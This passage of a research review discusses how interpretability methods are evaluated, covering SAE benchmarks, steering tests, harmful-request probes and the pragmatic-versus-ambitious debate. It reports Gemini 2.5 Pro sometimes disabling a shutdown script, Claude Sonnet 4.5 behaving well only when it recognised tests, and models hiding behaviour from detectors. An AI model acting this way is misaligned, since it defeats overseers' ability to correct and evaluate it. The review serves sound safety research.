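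Wu and colleagues also question how the experiments measured success. Intervening on the direction in the MLP reversed only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as finding nothing. A reduction in preference can look large when behaviour hardly changes. If a model gives the right name a probability of 50.5% and an intervention lowers it to 50.25%, the preference has fallen by half but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues reply that several heads contribute to the answer in this circuit, so we should not expect changing one component to reverse many answers.

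The criticism of the experiment on facts is more persuasive. Each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may match only the trivial rule "return the other prompt's answer", and would probably fail on other facts.

The two groups largely agree on the mathematics but disagree about what a successful intervention is evidence for. Someone who wants to control a model can use a dormant pathway, and for that purpose there is no illusion. But the results for the whole MLP and the random weights are good evidence that the MLP does not carry the signal in ordinary use. Of Manheim and Garrabrant's variants of Goodhart's law, the closest is causal, because the intervention creates the connection that makes it succeed. The case is also partly extremal, because the intervention works by giving the dormant part values outside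 its normal range.

### What the remedies can establish

Researchers have four main ways to check whether a score still tracks the variables a network uses.

Tests with known ground truth can refute a score decisively. If reconstruction error in a toy model is lower for mixed latents than for the true directions, a low error cannot guarantee that an SAE is right. Success in such a test is weaker evidence about real networks, because researchers decide what the artificial activations contain. In both of Chanin's toy models, every property has its own direction and the activation vector is their sum, so they can't test how a score behaves if the strong linear representation hypothesis is false. Results can also depend on the details of the artificial model. When Chanin varied them, the correlation between SCR and the true directions ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Researchers have also reverse engineered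 small networks, such as those for modular addition, without designing the answer in advance, but each of these networks performs only one task.

Untrained controls show whether a score depends on anything the network learned. They take much less work than a full explanation, and they would have exposed the weakness of average interpretability scores much earlier. But the choice of control affects the result. Random parameters with the same mean and variance as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than the parameters from before training did. Beating a control is only a first step, because an SAE could score far above it by describing learned by-products that no later layer uses.

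Testing interventions on held-out examples can expose a direction that works only on the examples used to find it, which is the problem with training on one pair of facts, but it doesn't reliably expose dormant pathways. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions for names on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording, and the misleading direction in the MLP still reduced the preference by 46.7%. Finding a dormant pathway takes other checks, such as swapping the whole component or seeing whether the intervention produces activations that never occur in ordinary runs.

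Using several measures helps most when they can fail for different reasons. In Chanin's audit, the average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 for SAEs of very different designs, but only 0.08 for similar ones. Among similar SAEs, a clear win on one measure is therefore weak evidence that the same SAE would win on another. Agreement between measures can also mislead, for example if they all favour latents for single words. Researchers also need to choose the measures before they see the results, because with dozens available, a new design is likely to come first on some by chance.

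## Choosing a description for a purpose

Some researchers would rather judge descriptions by what people can do with them, because scores meant to find the variables a network uses can favour the wrong description. On this view, a direction that reliably flags dangerous requests is useful whether or not the network computes with it. Others think that only continued reverse engineering will produce explanations that still hold when models change. In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI published opposing statements on the question.

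### The pragmatic programme

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that the company's interpretability team had turned away from trying to completely reverse engineer neural networks. The team's priority is to ensure that the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, goes well. It wants its research to be useful within about ten years. The team advises researchers to choose an intermediate goal, called a North Star, that serves this priority, and then a proxy task that measures progress towards that goal on today's models.

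The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intend) unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need to know how the model recognises a test to do this. They had derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

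Another case required no access to activations. The DeepMind team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that the system would shut down before it had finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested a conflict between the instruction to finish the problems and the instruction to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. Their explanation refers to instructions and priorities but not to any part of the network. The team recommends trying simple methods like this first and developing complicated ones only when they fail.

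The team doubts that complete reverse engineering is achievable, for several reasons. SAEs still reconstruct activations imperfectly, and the error shows no sign of going away. When researchers remove one component of a network, others partly compensate, which makes interventions hard to interpret. Models also increasingly work through long chains of reasoning and tool use, which a circuit for one predicted word doesn't cover. The team regrets having spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, because it couldn't say what a lower error would allow anyone to do.

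*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also concedes that reverse engineering might succeed with more time. The team wants part of the field to continue basic science, although its members disagree about how much. It would welcome a complicated method that demonstrably worked, but it insists that researchers should judge reverse engineering, like other methods, by results on tasks rather than by approximation error.

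One commenter objected that nobody can predict the uses of the most important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its expected effects within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The team accepts that its approach may miss some breakthroughs, but thinks researchers already favour curiosity-driven work too much.

### The case for continued reverse engineering

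*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Leo Gao, 2025) defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work. One of the two main reasons given by Gao, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, is that understanding a mechanism can distinguish between hypotheses that behavioural tests can't. For example, a model that shares its developers' aims and a model that only pretends to might act identically in every test. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, which can mislead the programmer. A proper debugger often reveals several wrong assumptions at once.

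The second reason is that future systems will probably differ from current ones, and researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing which changes to a model would defeat it. Without that knowledge, they are like someone who has fixed a program by changing settings until it worked and doesn't know when it will break again.

Gao also disputes the claim that progress in reverse engineering can't be measured. One demanding test replaces a latent's real activity with the activity its description predicts, then checks whether the model performs as well as before. Another, causal scrubbing, swaps in activations from other inputs wherever an explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests. Gao takes this to mean that there is plenty of room to improve, but when every method scores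 zero, researchers also can't tell which ones are closest to succeeding.

The evidence of progress comes from weaker tests. A 2022 account of how GPT-2 chooses between two names involved over 1,500 channels (more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each) and didn't explain the MLPs. Gao and colleagues later explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But they trained new models designed to have simple circuits, so the comparison doesn't show that the circuits inside existing models are that simple. Gao acknowledges this, and also that the approach can't scale to the most capable models and that full understanding may be impossible. The hope is that researchers could use a fully interpretable model the size of GPT-1 (OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018) to learn how to interpret the next one.

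In a reply to Gao, one reader questioned what full understanding would mean, since no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even answering a single question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could change the answer. If the goal is only to give better answers than other methods, it begins to resemble the pragmatic programme. The reader still supported most of the research Gao described, and thought much of it was more likely to apply to future systems.

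Another reader defended the ambitious side by arguing that if developers train a model until a detector of bad behaviour stops firing, the model may learn to hide the behaviour from the detector. A deeper understanding of the model might let them correct the cause instead. This is plausible, but it depends on gaining that understanding in time.

Other writers take less one-sided positions. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) points out that understanding has already led to better models. For example, discovering attention heads that continue repeated patterns helped researchers design new architectures. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) holds that both visions capture something important but are incomplete, and credits the pragmatic one with keeping research tied to actual behaviour and data.

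The question was still open in 2026. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno said they had designed the programme for a workshop at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) to foster debate between the pragmatic and ambitious approaches. Their abstract doesn't take a side. By then the two camps agreed on more than their titles suggest. Each wanted the other's research to continue, and they disagreed mainly about what new researchers in the field should do.

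### AxBench: detecting and steering

If usefulness is the standard, researchers need to compare descriptions on tasks. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how well different methods detect a concept in text and steer a model towards it. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, from the published labels of SAE latents. They had a language model write 144 training examples for each concept, half of which expressed it.

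For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method pushed it towards a concept. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. A model that talks fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question therefore scores zero. The researchers chose the strength of each push on half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half. The table gives averages over the four layers.

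| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
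| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

SAEs did poorly at both detection and steering when Wu and colleagues used published labels to choose the latent. Choosing it with labelled examples instead brought detection close to the best methods but didn't improve steering. The researchers attribute part of the poor result to the automatically generated labels, which often describe single words rather than broader ideas.

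The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and the worst in this table for steering, so a good description for one purpose can be a bad one for another. For example, suppose *c* is 1 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise, *n* is an unrelated background signal, and the activation vector is (*c* + *n*, *n*). Projecting onto (1, −1) gives exactly *c*, because the background cancels. But the network represents the concept by adding (1, 0). Steering by adding (1, −1) to a vector without the concept gives (*n* + 1, *n* − 1). A later layer that reads both signals would receive the concept at twice its normal strength and the background lowered by 1. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether this explains the probe's low steering score.

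### The reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that AxBench had underrated SAEs. They made the same distinction between reading and writing, using an SAE's encoder as a detector and its decoder directions for steering. Their main change was to label latents with human data. Users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, Jørgensen and Hansen measured the share of words in a post on which it fired, and looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They filtered out rare tags and latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept the best 50 matches.

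They repeated this for 11 topic areas and two layers of Gemma 2 9B. In several areas, steering with the chosen latents scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but below prompting. Randomly chosen latents with their published labels did about as badly as before. The chosen latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their published labels, so part of the gain came from choosing better latents, not only from better names.

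The result shows that some SAE latents are much better for steering than AxBench's averages suggest. It is weaker evidence that SAEs match fine-tuning, because the LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts and Jørgensen and Hansen didn't run LoRA on the new ones. Prompting improved when they switched to the simpler Stack Exchange tags, so LoRA might have improved too. They describe choosing a separate strength for each latent as another change, but Wu and colleagues report having done this for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same approach.

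Their examples show why a high score may not mean that steering is useful. With a latent for alcohol switched on, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned the user about excessive drinking. The answer scored 1.5 out of 2. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking what a latent does than for running a product.

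### SAE probes against simpler ones

For safety, companies want to detect when someone asks a model for help with something harmful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help with this. They expected that a probe using only a few SAE latents would not rely on accidental patterns in its training data, and so would work better on unfamiliar requests.

They trained probes on 4,046 examples of harmful and harmless requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some requests came with a jailbreak, extra text meant to make a model comply with something it should refuse. Others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. Another 3,850 examples came from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that the probes had not seen.

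| Probe | Familiar kinds of request | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe on the activation vector | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| About 20 SAE latents | Good | Distinctly worse |
| One SAE latent | Failed even on the training examples | Much worse |

Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap on new requests. An ordinary probe also did worse on these requests when given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation vector, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. The researchers can't say whether the model has a single representation of harmful intent that the SAE missed, or whether the ordinary probe combines many separate properties.

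The SAE did help in one way, because the team used its latents to discover that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, including whether they ended in brackets. The team corrected this before running the comparison, which also helped the ordinary probe, since it might otherwise have relied on this accidental difference.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 detection tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They first picked whichever of five ordinary probing methods did best on validation data. They then added SAE probes to the options, picked again, and measured whether the new pick did better on separate test data. This avoids the mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting the one that happens to do best on the test data.

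With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe came first in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding it as an option slightly lowered average test performance. It gave no meaningful average improvement when training examples were few or unbalanced. In separate comparisons, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression, a standard linear method, when some training labels were wrong, and they often did worse when test inputs differed from training inputs. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising early results for SAEs kept disappearing once the team found a strong enough baseline.

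These results are a good reason not to use current SAEs to detect a property that researchers can already define and give examples of. They provide little evidence about whether SAEs can reveal properties that nobody thought to look for, and the DeepMind team still recommends SAEs for that purpose.

### When a proxy task drifts from its goal

Goodhart's law still applies when descriptions are judged by their use, because a proxy task is itself a measure. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when its reasoning contains an admission such as "I should lie now". The detector could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss a model that deceives more carefully.

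Google DeepMind advises researchers to look for ways their proxy could diverge from the goal, to test on different data, and to replace the proxy if it no longer tracks the goal. It also recommends comparing every new method with simple baselines and limiting open-ended exploration to a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, before checking whether the findings help with a real task.

In *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (2026), Sohybe Amer broadly supports the pragmatic programme but argues that this advice leaves out the hardest part of replacing a drifted proxy, which is noticing the drift. The programme doesn't say who should look for it, when or how. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that research judged by both understanding and performance will end up serving performance, because black-box methods compete on the same measure without the extra work of examining a network's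 internals. For example, a tool that translates activations into sentences may score well yet invent the thoughts that researchers want to monitor. The essay asks researchers to be honest about whether they are pursuing understanding or performance.

The harmful-intent experiment partly answers Amer's objection. The probes with about 20 latents did well on familiar requests, and their weakness showed only on the new datasets and jailbreaks. Researchers can therefore set aside test data that differ from the training data in a known way, and ask someone outside the project to choose those data. Anthropic did something similar when one group of researchers gave a model a hidden goal and other groups tried to find it. But such tests can detect only the kinds of drift that someone thinks to include.

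The second objection is less convincing as a criticism of proxy tasks in general, because a task can require understanding. If researchers claim that one direction controls whether a model refuses requests, they can predict that removing it will make the model comply, and then check. The ambitious programme also uses proxies, and Gao expects researchers to find flaws in its tests of faithfulness and replace them with stricter ones.

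### Five purposes

A test is sufficient for a purpose if passing it would justify using the description for that purpose. A sufficient test can still miss some failures. The table below applies the evidence so far to five common purposes.

| Purpose | Description needed | Sufficient test | Failure the test would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | A direction or other edit that changes the target behaviour | On new prompts, it beats random edits of the same size and leaves a list of other behaviours unchanged | A side effect on something that is not on the list |
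| Detecting a known property | Any reading of the activations that tracks the property | It works on data from new sources at least as well as an ordinary linear probe | Reliance on a cue that accompanies the property in all the test data |
| Finding unknown problems | A broad catalogue in terms that people understand | Investigators find problems that others have planted without telling them | A natural problem unlike the planted ones |
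| Checking every case | Classes that together cover all the relevant inputs | A proof or exhaustive check that the network treats each class as claimed | A failure on inputs outside the stated range |
| Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs | The variables and operations that determine the answer | Predictions made in advance hold on withheld combinations and after interventions on intermediate steps | Another mechanism that takes over only in untested conditions |

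How closely a description must match the network's computational primitives depends on its purpose. A detector can work by reading a by-product that no later layer uses. A catalogue for finding problems can be useful even if it is incomplete, as catalogues built with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may be. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the known properties in artificial data, even though they explained about 71% of the variance.

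A description used to check every case needs to cover all the relevant inputs more than it needs to use the network's own variables. A mathematician commenting on Gao's post asked whether researchers might be able to explain a network separately on many small regions of its inputs without finding any explanation that holds everywhere. Such a case analysis would be enough for this purpose if the regions covered every relevant input, but it would not help with inputs outside them. Computational primitives therefore matter most for predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

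Anthropic's researchers used steering on Sonnet 4.5 to learn how the model would behave if it took a test for a real situation. They needed a direction that weakens the model's recognition of tests without otherwise changing how it acts, but the direction didn't have to be a computational primitive.

For a sufficient test, the researchers would first check that subtracting the vector makes the model less likely to treat new scenarios as tests. Next, they would subtract random vectors of the same length. If this raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to 3%, general disruption could account for three of the eight percentage points, leaving about five for the chosen direction. They would also apply the vector in situations that the model already takes to be real, where misaligned behaviour should not become more common. Finally, they would measure other things the vector might change,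 such as the model's willingness to follow harmful instructions.

The last check is necessary because a direction that seems specific to one concept may also affect others. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs and probes using several known concepts at once, including the sentiment and tense of a sentence. The directions they found usually responded to only one concept, but steering with one direction often changed several concepts, which a test on a single concept would have missed.

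Even a vector that passed every part of the test could mislead. It might reduce the model's caution in a way nobody thought to measure, making the model misbehave more often than it does in real situations. Or the model might have a second representation of being tested that the vector leaves intact. It would then still recognise some tests and behave well in them, so the true rate of misbehaviour would be higher than 8%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes separating a real effect on test awareness from side effects as a core difficulty. The result is good evidence that the original 0% was misleading, but weaker evidence that 8% is the right figure.

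### The explanatory object as a hypothesis

A purpose narrows the choice of description, but it doesn't settle which parts of a network will serve. Researchers often begin with the parts that their favourite method finds, such as neurons or latents, and then assume that the behaviour is organised in the same way. Hu and colleagues, who suggest testing this choice against finer and coarser alternatives, also ask researchers to state exactly what they want to explain. Their proposal has five principles:

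1. Treat the choice of parts as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that the parts contain from information that the network uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
4. Work out how the parts depend on each other, as well as what each one does.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions and across networks, and use the result to reconsider the choice of parts.

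Every finding depends partly on how researchers made the measurement, and this principle underlies all the others. Researchers can follow the principles in any order, and a single study may address only some of them.

For example, while a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in a planning area on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. The two sides might maintain this activity independently, or each might depend on the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but soon returned to its earlier pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. The results suggest that either side can maintain the plan and that the connection between them lets one restore the other.

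Someone who had recorded and silenced only one side might have concluded that it repairs itself. The experiment on both sides shows that the connected pair is a better thing to explain than either side alone. Language models also compensate for removed components, so a small effect from removing a component doesn't prove that it was unimportant.

Hu and colleagues support their principles with cases from neuroscience and AI, but they haven't tested whether researchers who follow them reach better explanations. They also don't say when to stop comparing alternatives, except that the search need not cover every possible level. A stated purpose can help researchers decide when to stop, because it determines which differences between the alternatives matter.

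The harmful-intent probe may detect a single representation of harmful intent in Gemma, or it may add up separate representations of violence, fraud and other harms. If there is a single representation, changing it should affect how the model handles requests involving any of these harms. If there are several, researchers should be able to change the model's response to fraud without changing its response to violence. A company that only wants to flag the kinds of request in its test data can use the probe in either case. To know whether the probe will recognise a new kind of harm, the company needs to find out which of these is true.
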